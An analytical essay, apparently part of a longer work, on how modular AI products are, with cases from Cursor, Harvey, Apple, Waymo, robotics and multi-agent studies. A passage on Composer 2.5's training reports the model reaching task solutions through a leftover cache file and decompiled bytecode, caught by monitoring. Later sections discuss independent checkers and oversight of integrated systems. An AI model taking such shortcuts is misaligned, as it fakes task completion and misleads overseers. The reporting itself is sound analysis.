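On March 19, 2026, Cursor released Composer 2 at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's own benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.2% and cost ten times as much as Composer 2, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 63.9% and cost five to six times as much.

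The launch post presented Composer 2 as Cursor's new model and did not mention Kimi K2.5. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), users spotted references to Kimi and pressed Cursor to explain. Moonshot then publicly congratulated Cursor and said that it used the model through Fireworks, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership (post reproduced in Willison, 2026). Aman Sanger, a Cursor co-founder, conceded that "it was a miss to not mention the Kimi base". Cursor's later technical report names the base model.

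Customers therefore had no easy way to learn which base model the product used. Anyone who had Composer 2 write code and Kimi K2.5 review it in those first days probably didn't know that the two models were closely related.

Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 partly for how cheaply and quickly it would run. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* also lists tests of each candidate's coding knowledge, how well it predicted Cursor's own code, and how well it tracked a changing state. These criteria are sensible for a product, but none concerns how easily anyone could later separate the resulting model into parts.

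### How much of Composer is Kimi

According to eWeek, Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the base model. The Decoder reported the figure as a quarter of the "pretraining", but eWeek's version fits better with what Cursor said about its next model, Composer 2.5, released in May 2026. *Introducing Composer 2.5* confirms that the new model started from the same version of Kimi K2.5 as Composer 2, and The Decoder's article on the release reports that 85% of the computing went into Cursor's own training.

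If Kimi K2.5 accounted for a quarter of the total computing for Composer 2, Cursor's own training accounted for the other three quarters, or three times as much as Kimi K2.5. For Composer 2.5, Kimi K2.5's share was 15% and Cursor's was 85%, or about 5.7 times as much. The computing Cursor used for its own training therefore increased by almost 90% in a couple of months.

These shares also limit how much Cursor could have saved by starting from Kimi. If it could have made the same models from scratch by doing Moonshot's part of the computing as well as its own, it saved 25% of the computing for Composer 2 and 15% for Composer 2.5. Thomson Reuters, which adapted its base much less, probably saved four-fifths or more of the cost.

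Developing a base model takes more computing than its final training run. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took 12% and 23% of research computing at two other Chinese developers. If Moonshot likewise used five units of computing to develop Kimi for every unit in the finished model, a newcomer without Kimi would have needed about 10.7 units instead of 5.7, so reuse saved nearly half. This estimate leaves out Cursor's own experiments, which would lower the proportion saved, and whatever Cursor paid under its commercial agreement.

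Build Fast with AI, a training site, describes a chart from Cursor that splits the base model's 15% evenly between Kimi K2 and the further training that turned it into Kimi K2.5. If the description is accurate, two companies trained one set of weights in at least three large rounds to produce Composer 2.5.

The share of computing doesn't measure how much of a model's knowledge came from each company. Sanger told Bloomberg that Composer 2 was trained only on code and added, "It won't help you do your taxes." At most, that describes Cursor's part of the training, and according to the technical report, even that data was mostly, not entirely, code. The base model, Kimi K2.5, is a general model, and further training on code may weaken its other abilities without deleting them. Sanger's remark isn't evidence that the model's abilities are limited to code unless somebody has tried hard to get tax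 advice out of it.

### A model made to fit its tools

Composer 2, like other fully fine-tuned copies, is only weakly modular in production and not modular in operation or under change. Much of Cursor's training also tied the model more closely to the software around it.

Cursor trained the model with its product's own tools. It rewarded correct code, good style and clear communication, and penalised habits that annoy users, such as making a to-do list and not finishing the items. When the model began to write long chains of reasoning into code comments, or to use the terminal for everything, Cursor added further rewards to discourage these habits.

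For Composer 2.5, Cursor wanted to correct individual mistakes in very long sessions. A session may contain hundreds of tool calls, so one call to a tool that doesn't exist hardly affects the final score. Cursor inserted a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a reminder of which tools were available, and looked at how the hint changed the model's probabilities for its next output. It then trained the model to produce those probabilities without the hint.

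This makes the training signal local, but the correction still changes weights that the model uses for everything else. An engineer can identify the moment in the session that prompted the change, but not a part of the network that contains it. Cursor would have to retest the whole model to find out whether improving its tool calls had made it worse at something else.

Training on harder tasks also led the model to find unexpected workarounds. Cursor made some tasks by deleting a feature from a working program and asking the model to restore it. In one case, the model used a leftover cache file to work out what the deleted function had looked like. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct a third-party software interface. Cursor found these workarounds with monitoring tools that tracked the model's behavior. This kind of oversight doesn't require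 the model to have separable parts.

The close fit seems to have paid off. In July 2026, Cursor published scores and average costs per task on a newer version of its benchmark, including these:

| Model and setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, maximum | 72.9% | $18.02 |
| Opus 4.7, maximum | 64.8% | $11.02 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 64.3% | $4.37 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 |
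| GPT-5.5, high | 62.6% | $3.59 |

Composer 2.5 cost an eighth as much as GPT-5.5 at its best setting and scored about one point lower. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored almost ten points higher than Composer 2.5 but cost about 33 times as much. Whether the higher price is worth paying depends on how much a failed task costs the customer. If a programmer has to spend an hour cleaning up after each failure, almost ten more successes per hundred tasks could be worth the extra $17 or so per task.

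Cursor wrote the benchmark and trained Composer for the kind of work in it, so an outside test is more convincing. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index of coding tasks, compared with 67 for Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5. Composer's average cost was $0.44 a task, and Opus's was $4.14.

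Those higher scores came from running Opus and GPT-5.5 in their own makers' coding tools. In Cursor's tool, both did worse than Composer. A company can switch models from a menu in Cursor's editor, but it loses some performance unless the new model suits the tools as well as the old one did. The model is separate enough from the tools for a user to choose between models, but less so for an overseer who wants to replace a component without losing anything else.

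### From a shared base to a parent company's model

In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor also announced that it was training a much larger model "from scratch" with SpaceXAI, the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX, using ten times as much total computing. If that means ten times Composer 2.5's total, it comes to about 67 of the units above, of which Kimi K2.5 would have contributed 1.5%. At that scale, reusing the old base would save little computing, and a company that starts from scratch can choose the network's size and design.

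Cursor could not easily have paid for such a run alone, if at all. In April 2026, SpaceX obtained the right to either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for their joint work. It agreed to buy Cursor in June and completed the purchase in August. Cursor gained access to Colossus 2, a data centre with computing power equal to a million of Nvidia's H100 chips.

At a company conference in June, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the new model had 1.5 trillion weights, was trained from scratch on more than 100,000 chips, and was a general model, not just one for programming (智东西, 2026, *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数"核弹"*). In early July, 鲍 relayed a report that SpaceX and Cursor would release their joint model within days (*SpaceX与Cursor最快本周三发布联合AI模型，剑指Opus 4.8及GPT-5.5*). Grok 4.5 came out that week, and Moon called it the first model that SpaceXAI trained with Cursor (2026, *SpaceXAI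 launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). It is almost certainly the model Truell described.

Cursor therefore did not reuse Moonshot's weights for its next model after Composer 2.5. Instead, it helped its parent company, SpaceXAI, make Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI also sells Grok 4.5 to its own customers for programming, law and finance, so many uses still share the training cost.

The price per token also rose. 钛媒体's *SpaceXAI联手Cursor发布Grok 4.5，面向编程与智能体任务* lists Grok 4.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, which is four times Composer 2.5's price for input and 2.4 times its price for output. A customer's bill also depends on how many tokens each model uses. Cursor offered both models, so customers could still choose the cheaper, specialized one.

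Cursor does build systems from several running parts, but each part is a whole agent. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes how Cursor used swarms of agents, with different mixes of models, to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program. A swarm with better coordination produced similar quality to an older one at a fraction of the cost. The saving came from how the agents divided and combined their work, which has little to do with the cost of pretraining. The agents also worked through a version control system, a shared store of code and its history, so someone overseeing them would need to follow changes there as well as their messages.

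### Harvey's margin

Harvey's problem was the cost of running other companies' models. Its gross margin fell from about 50% at the start of 2026 to minus 50% by June, meaning that the direct cost of serving customers rose from about 50 cents to $1.50 per dollar of revenue. Constantin (2026), in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*, relays the margin figures from Bloomberg, which got them from a person familiar with the matter.

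Customers began using Harvey's agents far more after an update in March, and Harvey says its token use rose twentyfold during the year. OpenAI and Anthropic charged for that usage on top of a subscription, so every extra search and draft added to Harvey's costs, which grew faster than its revenue.

A jump in volume like this can quickly change the case for a specialised model. Running-cost savings that would have taken five years to repay a model's development at January's volume would repay it in three months at twenty times that volume. Harvey released Tenet, its adapted version of Kimi K3, in August, and the company's margin then turned positive.

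The timing suggests that adapting a base model saved Harvey money, but outsiders can't tell how much. Bloomberg's sources also mentioned "other changes" to how Harvey used AI, and Harvey declined to discuss its finances. To raise its margin from minus 50% to above zero, Harvey had to cut its cost per dollar of revenue by more than a third, through lower costs, higher prices or both. Sending easy work to cheaper rented models could account for part of that cut.

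Unlike Cursor, Harvey combined reuse with something much closer to separate components. Tenet's adapter is modular mainly in how it is produced. If the specialised models that Tenet calls on exchange only documents and text, they can also be modular in how they run, and Harvey could replace one without retraining the others.

Harvey still rents models too. At an investor forum, Anthropic showed a slide about startups building their own models and said that Harvey needs Opus for its hardest tasks. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so. But if that's true, Harvey uses its own model for most work and an expensive general one for the rest, which is the arrangement that running costs favour. The shared base made Tenet affordable, and the difference in cost between easy and difficult work gave Harvey a reason to use several models.

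Other companies seem to be making similar calculations. Decagon, which sells customer-service agents, sends 80% of its customers' queries through its own models. Abridge, which makes software that writes up doctors' visits, is building a clinical model from one of Nvidia's downloadable models. Ramp, which manages business spending, is considering training a model for the first time. Its co-chief executive, Karim Atiyeh, said of the idea, "It made absolutely no sense a year ago." Decagon's figure implies some division of work between models, but Abridge's and Ramp's plans give little indication of how many parts their finished products will have.

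### Apple's adapters

Apple's constraint was the limited memory of a phone. It wanted one small language model to do many jobs, such as summarising notifications, proofreading and suggesting replies to email. Its 2024 report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* describes a model of about 3 billion weights that stays on the phone, with a separate adapter for each kind of task. The phone loads adapters as it needs them and can swap one for another.

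Apple compressed its base model to an average of about 3.7 bits per weight, so it takes up roughly 1.4 gigabytes. Ten fully fine-tuned copies would need 14 gigabytes. If each adapter takes 50 megabytes, one base and ten adapters need 1.9 gigabytes. Saving this space also makes it cheap for a supplier to serve many customers from one base, but on a phone it can determine whether a feature is possible.

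Apple also trained an adapter to recover some of the quality lost in compression. The teams responsible for particular features started from that adapter and trained it further, so the features shared a starting adapter as well as the base model. As long as the phone used only one adapter at a time, each team could change its own without affecting the other teams' features. A bad update to the proofreading adapter, for example, would not affect summaries. However, any one adapter can affect everything the model does while it is on.

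The base is much harder to replace. Apple let outside developers train adapters in 2025, but according to its documentation, each adapter works with only one version of the base model, so developers have to train again when Apple updates it. In Baldwin and Clark's terms, the base is a visible module, and the people who train the adapters bear much of the cost of replacing it.

Apple now relies on another company's base model for at least some of its own models. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement under which the next generation of Apple's foundation models would build on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Apple said that its AI features would continue to run on its devices and its own servers. The agreement strongly supports the first premise, because Apple is one of the few companies that could easily afford to pretrain a leading model. It is weaker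 evidence for the second, because the agreement makes economic sense whether Apple puts adapters on a model derived from Gemini or trains all of its weights.

### Family trees of models

Most companies don't publish accounts like these, but many developers publish their models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. They built family trees by using the information attached to each model to link it to the one its developer had started from. Some trees were very large, with long chains of developers fine-tuning models that others had already fine-tuned.

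Laufer and colleagues compared the models' recorded traits, such as their languages, licences and descriptions, as a biologist might compare related species. Models in the same family resembled each other more than they resembled models outside it. But two models made from the same parent tended to be more alike than either was to the parent. They suggest this is because developers change models quickly and in similar directions. For example, many derived models listed only English when their ancestors had listed several languages.

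The trees are good evidence that reuse is common. But a weekend experiment counts the same as a serious product, and the trees don't include any model whose maker keeps the weights private, such as Composer 2. A count weighted by revenue or use might look very different.

A family tree also records only which model each one was built from. A parent and child are usually two versions of a whole model, and they don't exchange anything when they run. Adapters are an exception because they stay in separate files from the base model, but the two still run as one network. The branching therefore doesn't make the resulting models modular in operation. Like Hora's subassemblies, the earlier models only make the later ones easier to build.

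Accurate records of models' ancestry would help an overseer find every product that might have inherited a fault, but developers fill in these records voluntarily. Laufer and colleagues found that derived models often had more permissive licences than their parents, in many cases contrary to the parents' terms. A large company can also leave out the parent altogether, as Cursor did with Kimi.

### Companies that just rent

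News coverage overrepresents startups that build their own models, because those that write better instructions for an existing model usually don't get an article. In a 2024 survey of 600 US technology managers, the investment firm Menlo Ventures found that only 9% of models in production were fine-tuned. That figure is now old, and Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which gains when companies rent models. Even so, the finding is consistent with the fact that using a model unchanged is the cheapest way to reuse it.

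Cursor, Harvey and Ramp all started by renting models, which makes sense while volume is low. Atiyeh's remark suggests that a growing company can quickly reach the point where renting is no longer the better choice. Renting could become the better choice again if prices for general models keep falling.

A company that rents one model and builds its whole product on it is the clearest counterexample to the second premise. Such a product can still be modular at a higher level if the company keeps its instructions, tools and tests separate from the supplier's model. The company can then try a different supplier without rebuilding everything, but judging by the coding scores, the new model may not work as well with the same tools.

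### When the supplier leaves

A company that builds on another company's model can lose access if the supplier ends the contract. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would wind down its contract with Cursor, with a proposed shutoff date of November 12. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It gave Cursor the longest notice the contract allowed, about eleven weeks, and refused to supply its forthcoming model, Astra.

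Cursor didn't depend on OpenAI alone. Grok 4.5 was already available on every Cursor plan (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). Cursor could remove one supplier's models and keep the rest running, which is modularity under change at the level of whole models, though programmers who preferred OpenAI's models were worse off. By November, the "Models" menu on Cursor's website (*AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*) listed Grok and a page of test results. The menu isn't a full list of what customers can use, but it is a fair guide to what the owner wants to sell.

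Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, has pointed to an earlier case, in which Anthropic cut off Windsurf, another coding company, while building Claude Code. Mensch was making a sales argument for his own company's downloadable models, but the conflict of interest he described is real. A supplier that also sells a finished product has a reason to restrict customers that become competitors.

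Constantin explains that Europe's rules on switching between cloud services protect customers who want to change suppliers, but not customers whose supplier wants to stop serving them. An interface that works with several models helps in both cases, provided that another supplier has a good enough model.

Fine-tuning a rented model can make a company more dependent on its supplier. Several large developers have sold fine-tuning as a service, starting with OpenAI, which offered it for GPT-3 in 2021. The customer uploads examples and pays to use the resulting model, but the supplier keeps the weights. If the supplier withdraws the base model or ends the contract, the customer loses the adapted model but keeps its examples and tests. Harvey, by contrast, can keep running Kimi K3 with its own adapter even if Moonshot stops developing models.

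Companies that build on downloadable weights can still depend on other suppliers. Cursor trained and ran Composer 2 through Fireworks, so it relied on another company's machines and on a commercial agreement. Having today's weights also doesn't give anyone a right to the next version. Moonshot had practical reasons to release Kimi K3, as Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Three days after announcing the model in July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Releasing the weights could let other companies serve the model on their own chips. If Moonshot had enough chips of its own, it might see less reason to release the next model's weights.

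James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Krywko about a different concern. A developer can release a model's weights without disclosing the training data or process, so a builder may not know what is in the model. Harvey can inspect every weight in Kimi K3 but still can't reconstruct how Moonshot produced them. Harvey has protected itself against losing access to the base model, but it still has to test the model to find out what it will do.

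## Whether separate parts survive training as a whole

Harvey trained its specialised models separately, but it might get better memos by training them all together on the finished work. A product's components can stop being separate when they are trained this way.

### One language service with three customers

In a 2019 online discussion of Drexler's report, one reader asked why services couldn't remain separate and still train each other. The reader imagined a language service that turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, which a translator, a text classifier and a spelling corrector then use. When one of these three makes a mistake, it sends an error signal back, and the language service adjusts its weights.

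Training the parts together could improve all three products. Suppose the language service has learned to represent "colour" and "color" almost identically. This doesn't hurt the classifier, but the spelling corrector can't recover a difference missing from its input. The corrector's error signals would push the language service to preserve that difference.

However, all three customers depend on the same weights. If the developers weight them equally, training reduces

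total error = translation error + classification error + spelling error

If an adjustment prevents five translation mistakes per thousand texts and causes one new classification mistake, training will tend to make it because it lowers the total number of mistakes. A change meant to improve one product can now make another worse, even though the three products still don't exchange anything while they run. An engineer who adds translation data therefore has to retest the classifier and the spelling corrector too.

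Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had summarised Drexler's report, broadly agreed that services could be trained like this but thought they would become opaque, because the shared numbers would increasingly suit the services that used them and become harder for people to interpret. In general, he expected that the more developers integrated services, the harder it would be to tell what information a service lacked or to notice malicious behaviour.

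Shah also expected competition to favour integration. He thought a well-integrated system would outperform a modular one at any particular task, given enough computing, data and model size. He expected developers to build modular systems first and gradually replace them. His evidence included large gains in computer vision, language processing and robotics after the move to end-to-end training. He limited the claim to performance at the task, and agreed that structured systems would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

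Drexler replied that direct links between skills such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek are likely to be sparse. He attributed this to the tasks themselves, not to the limits of human minds. He added that whatever mechanisms integrate skills inside a single agent, including opaque lists of numbers and joint fine-tuning, could also integrate services. This reasonably answers the charge that services would perform worse, but it makes Shah's worry about opacity more pressing. Shah suspected that tasks look sparsely connected only because human thinking is limited, and admitted that he didn't know how to argue the point further.

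Another participant suggested connecting the internal layers of two networks that do different tasks, then checking whether training gives the connections large weights. Experiments on transfer are a partial substitute for this test. Hernandez and colleagues found that pretraining on ordinary text helps a model learn Python, which suggests that the two skills overlap a good deal in learning. But a program that writes Python doesn't need to call a program that reads novels. Skills can therefore share a lot of training and still need few connections when they run, so Shah and Drexler could both be partly right.

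### Speech

A voice assistant can be a chain of three models, in which a recogniser turns speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a synthesiser reads it aloud. Alternatively, an audio model can take in the sound directly, often through a connector like those that join image networks to language models. *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) reports that most practical systems are still chains, partly because developers can replace one component at a time. But each stage waits for the one before, so the total delay can be far longer than the fraction of a second people leave between turns in conversation.

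A single model can be much faster than a chain of models. In *Attention-guided Evidence Grounding for Spoken Question Answering* (2026), a single model that finds evidence for spoken questions scored 80.0 out of 100 and took 238 milliseconds, while the most accurate chain scored 79.1 and took 625 milliseconds.

The gap was wider for spoken commands to a drone. *End-to-End Voice Intent Recognition for Spontaneous Human-Drone Interaction with Naive Users* (2026) reports 93% accuracy in 7 milliseconds for a single model, and 79% in 202 milliseconds for a chain. A text model reached 96% on transcripts typed by people, so most of the chain's errors probably began in the recogniser. The single model was trained with help from a text model, and its accuracy fell to 82% without that help. A version built on a general multilingual speech model reached 68%, compared with the chain's 79%.

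Comparisons like these can mislead if the audio model and the chain contain different language models. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) therefore compared each of three audio models with a chain made of the speech recogniser Whisper and the language model that the audio model was built on. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its chain. When both put a news story in the wrong category, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time. The transcription was correct in 81% of these joint errors, so those errors came from the language model they shared. Qwen2-Audio, another of the three, agreed with its chain much less often.

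Billa also found something like a transcript inside Ultravox. About a third of the words and word fragments decoded from its last layer appeared in the true transcript. Given this rough text, a separate copy of the language model sorted news stories much as Ultravox did. But when the copy judged whether film reviews were positive, it was right only 51% of the time, no better than guessing.

When Billa erased text-related information from Ultravox's internal numbers, accuracy fell to almost zero on every task. Erasing the same amount at random lowered accuracy on the news task by four points. This suggests that Ultravox relies on the internal text. But guessing among the four news categories would score 25%, so a score near zero probably means that the erasure stopped the model from giving usable answers at all, which makes the result harder to interpret.

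Even if an audio model transcribes speech internally, an overseer can't correct the transcript before the model uses it or install a better recogniser, as they could in a chain. Software can edit the text between a chain's stages, and *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) gives this as a reason why chains are more reliable.

Chains also handled noise better in Billa's tests. With background chatter as loud as the speaker, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 90.4% to 80.2% at judging film reviews, while the strongest chain lost 2.6 points. Gemini's two-point lead over that chain in quiet conditions became a deficit of almost six points.

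Audio models should have an advantage where tone matters, since a transcript leaves tone out. Gemini was eight points ahead of the strongest chain at detecting sarcasm, but it only tied with the chain at recognising emotions, where the other three audio models scored 8 to 22 points lower. All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may make better use of tone.

Engineers can shorten the delay without merging the parts. In *Endpoint Anticipation for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue*, Udupa, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict when a speaker is about to finish, so that the later stages can start early. This saved 505 milliseconds on average but required 28.4% more speculative computation, some of which is wasted when the prediction is wrong. *Hiding Tool Latency* reports that, on a phone, starting lookups while the user was still talking cut the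 median wait from 5.79 seconds to 4.60. *ChipChat* (2025) passes speech through a chain continuously, also to reduce delay, and cites several studies in which chains of strong components were more accurate than single speech models.

In many of these cases, the choice therefore depends on how much delay is acceptable. A drone has to respond at once, so a single model makes sense. For a bank's telephone service, a readable transcript may be worth another half second of delay.

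### Images and text

A builder can join an image network to another organisation's language model, or train one network on pictures and words from the start. For *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025), Shukor, Fini and colleagues at Apple and Sorbonne University trained 457 models to compare the two designs. In "late fusion", an image network processes the picture before the language part receives it. In "early fusion", a single network processes patches of the picture and words together, starting at its first layer.

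Early fusion and late fusion performed about equally well. In both, ten times as much computing reduced the loss by about 11%. After fine-tuning, versions with 1.5 billion weights averaged 47.6% for early fusion and 46.8% for late fusion on questions about images. Early fusion trained faster, used less memory and needed fewer weights for a given training budget, so it would also be cheaper to run. Very detailed images could change that, because the main network would have to process many more patches.

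Shukor and colleagues trained each design as a whole, starting from random weights, so neither was assembled from separately trained parts. Their experiment shows that a separate image network doesn't inherently perform better, but it doesn't show whether a builder should reuse one that already exists.

A smaller experiment tested reuse by starting some models from a language model with a billion weights, already trained on more than two trillion tokens of text. Models that started from random weights caught up on picture captions after fewer than 100 billion tokens of mixed training. They could need as many as a trillion to catch up on text and on documents that mix text with pictures.

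Because the models were the same size, tokens are a rough measure of computing, and the break-even formula applies. If each reuse saves a builder at most a trillion tokens, a base trained on more than two trillion needs at least three uses to break even. For captions alone, it would need more than 20. Shukor and colleagues suggest that training from scratch could be more efficient once the computing used to train the base is included. That is right for a company that would have to train the base itself, but a company that can download one still saves computing by joining existing parts.

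Another experiment divided the work inside an early-fusion model, using a mixture of experts. In one version, engineers assigned pictures to one expert and text to another. In the other, a router learned which of eight experts to use. The learned version did better. Its experts specialised in pictures or text mainly in the early and final layers and shared more of the work in between.

This fits Ngo's view that people are poor judges of where to put the boundaries. An engineer would probably have guessed that pictures and text need separate treatment, but not at which layers the separation would help. So a builder with enough mixed data and computing has little reason to divide a model into an image part and a language part. In practice, builders still do so mostly because somebody has already paid for the parts.

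### Driving

Self-driving cars once had separate programs for seeing, predicting and planning, many of them written by hand. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, said Tesla had used an explicit modular approach "because it was so much easier to debug". According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla replaced that approach with an end-to-end design because the company found human values very hard to write as code. For example, a driver stuck behind a delivery van has to weigh the delay against the risk of crossing into the oncoming lane, and no simple rule covers every street. Wayve, a British company, trains a single network for the whole driving task and argues that this design adapts more easily to new cities.

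Waymo also trains its system as a whole, but requires it to produce outputs that engineers can check. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes components that exchange learned lists of numbers and pass error signals all the way back during training, much as the language service and its customers do. The system also produces explicit descriptions of objects, their attributes and the layout of the road.

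Waymo has also moved towards fewer models. The company says that fewer are better, but that it won't combine everything into a single black box and has added an independent layer (Waymo, 2026). Unofficial notes titled *Waymo Safety Methodology* describe a separate layer that checks each planned path before the car follows it.

Such a check doesn't require anyone to understand how the planner works. If the list of objects includes a cyclist and the planned path runs through the cyclist's position, ordinary software can reject the path. But if the network that produces the list misses the cyclist, a checker that relies on that list will approve the path. The explicit outputs are most useful for catching bad decisions about objects the system has detected. To catch objects it has missed, the checker needs its own source of information, such as a separate sensor and a separately trained model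 to interpret the sensor's data.

In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks because even the best models hallucinate. Waymo has an obvious interest in saying this, since it has worked on its own approach for more than 15 years. Still, the argument has some force because it is difficult to certify a car by driving it.

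Suppose a company wants 95% confidence that its cars cause fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If such crashes happen independently at exactly that rate, the chance of none in 300 million miles is e⁻³, or about 5%. The company therefore needs about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo's driverless fleet has covered about 200 million miles in total. If the company then retrains the entire network, those 300 million miles are evidence about the previous version.

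A fixed checker doesn't solve this, but Waymo can test it against millions of recorded situations and keep it unchanged while the planner improves. The need to certify gives Waymo more reason to keep some boundaries between parts than driving performance does.

### Robots

In robotics, developers have found that training everything together can damage an expensive pretrained part. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes adding a smaller network, the action expert, to a model that already understands pictures and language. The action expert produces precise movements quickly. Without it, one of the company's earlier models took about three quarters of a second to generate one second of movement, and needed twice as long to clear a table.

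The action expert starts with random weights, so its early error signals are of little use to the pretrained model and can disrupt what it learned in pretraining if they flow back into it. In one example, a robot told to put a spoon in a bin picked up a piece of trash instead. Keeping the pretrained model fixed prevents this disruption, but the robot then scored 0% because the model had never learned to represent the information a robot needs.

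Driess and colleagues therefore let information flow forwards but blocked the error signals flowing back. If h is the pretrained model's list of numbers, the action expert computes

movement = f(sg(h))

where sg, for "stop gradient", leaves h unchanged when the robot runs but makes its derivative zero during training. The action expert can then learn from h without altering the weights that produced it. Meanwhile, the pretrained model learns about movement from a separate exercise, in which it predicts actions in the form of tokens, as if they were words. It also continues to train on ordinary pictures and text.

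An earlier model without this protection needed 7.5 times as many training steps to clear a table equally well. The extra exercise adds about 20% to the computation for training. If each step otherwise takes the same amount of computation, the new method still needs less than a sixth as much as the earlier model.

Despite that saving, the evidence for blocking the signals is mixed. When Driess and colleagues let the signals through but kept training on pictures and text, the robot also followed instructions well, so the general data provides some of the protection. On a public test with a different robot, the new method scored 0.55 and the earlier model 0.49, each with a margin of error of 0.09. On one set of long simulated tasks, the new method did worse than a rival method.

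Blocking the signals lets engineers retrain the action expert without affecting the rest of the model, but if they retrain the pretrained part, they have to test the action expert again and perhaps retrain it. The two parts also exchange numbers at many layers while the robot runs, so they don't operate as separate modules. An overseer gets a limited guarantee about retraining but can't interpret what the parts exchange.

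Applied to the language service, this would mean ignoring error signals from a new spelling corrector until it was reasonably good, or permanently. Shah was right that integration helps, since the fixed model failed completely, but the developers got the best results by integrating less than they could have. Less integration worked better here because robot demonstrations teach a model how to move but include few of the objects and instructions it will encounter, so its knowledge from pictures and text is worth protecting.

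### Teams of agents

Agents that exchange text stay separate most easily, because developers usually assign their roles through instructions without changing the weights. A team of agents makes more model calls than one agent does, so a fair test of whether the separation is worthwhile must allow the single agent the same number of calls.

*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of three (a planner, an executor and a critic). Every role used the same small model, and both setups had the same number of calls for improving their instructions. On 134 simulated household tasks, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference well within what chance could produce. The team made 1.8 times as many calls per task, and the critic never changed the executor's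 decision. A company willing to pay for those extra calls could instead run one agent on a model that costs 1.8 times as much per call.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) explains the result with the data processing inequality, which implies that an ideal reader would do at least as well with the original information as with a summary of it. Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require linking several facts, giving one agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best kind of team averaged 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens, the gap was less than half a percentage point.

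Real models use their input imperfectly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the input with random words, a team of agents that worked in steps did better than a single agent. Dividing the work can help when the input is so corrupted that one agent fails to pick out the relevant information.

Some jobs are also much easier to divide than others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. On financial analysis, a coordinated team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent studied news and regulation, another read company filings, a third looked at operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. This arrangement resembles the patchwork that Tomašev and colleagues imagine.

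In a crafting game where each step depends on the last, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, while agents working independently succeeded 17.0% of the time. A single agent could make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. A coordinated team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Averaged over all six kinds of task, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

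Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Models have improved considerably since these tests, so single agents have probably passed that threshold on many more jobs. The threshold is only a rough guide, because the formula behind it explains less than half of the variation in results. The tests also matched single agents and teams on the number of steps rather than on cost, and some of the successful teams were more expensive.

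The largest comparison is less favourable to teams. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine studies and found that teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower, on average, than a single model given repeated attempts or a matched budget. Of 123 teams that beat a single model's first attempt, 53 lost their lead when the model could try several times and vote among its answers. Where the studies matched a particular resource, the average shortfall was only 1.2 points. Six of the nine studies were designed to question the value of teams, so the average may overstate the shortfall.

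One of the nine, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), reports contrary results. On a broad knowledge test, debate between agents gained 1.3 points over repeated attempts that used comparable computing, and a method in which models combine one another's answers gained 2.7. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, with a small model on the same test, debate scored 1.5 points lower than repeated attempts, but the uncertainty range included a modest gain.

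More worryingly, five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions after debating, while five independent attempts did so for only 2.4%. An overseer who treats agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore do better with independent attempts. The debate also used as many tokens as about 22 separate attempts, because the agents had to process each other's messages.

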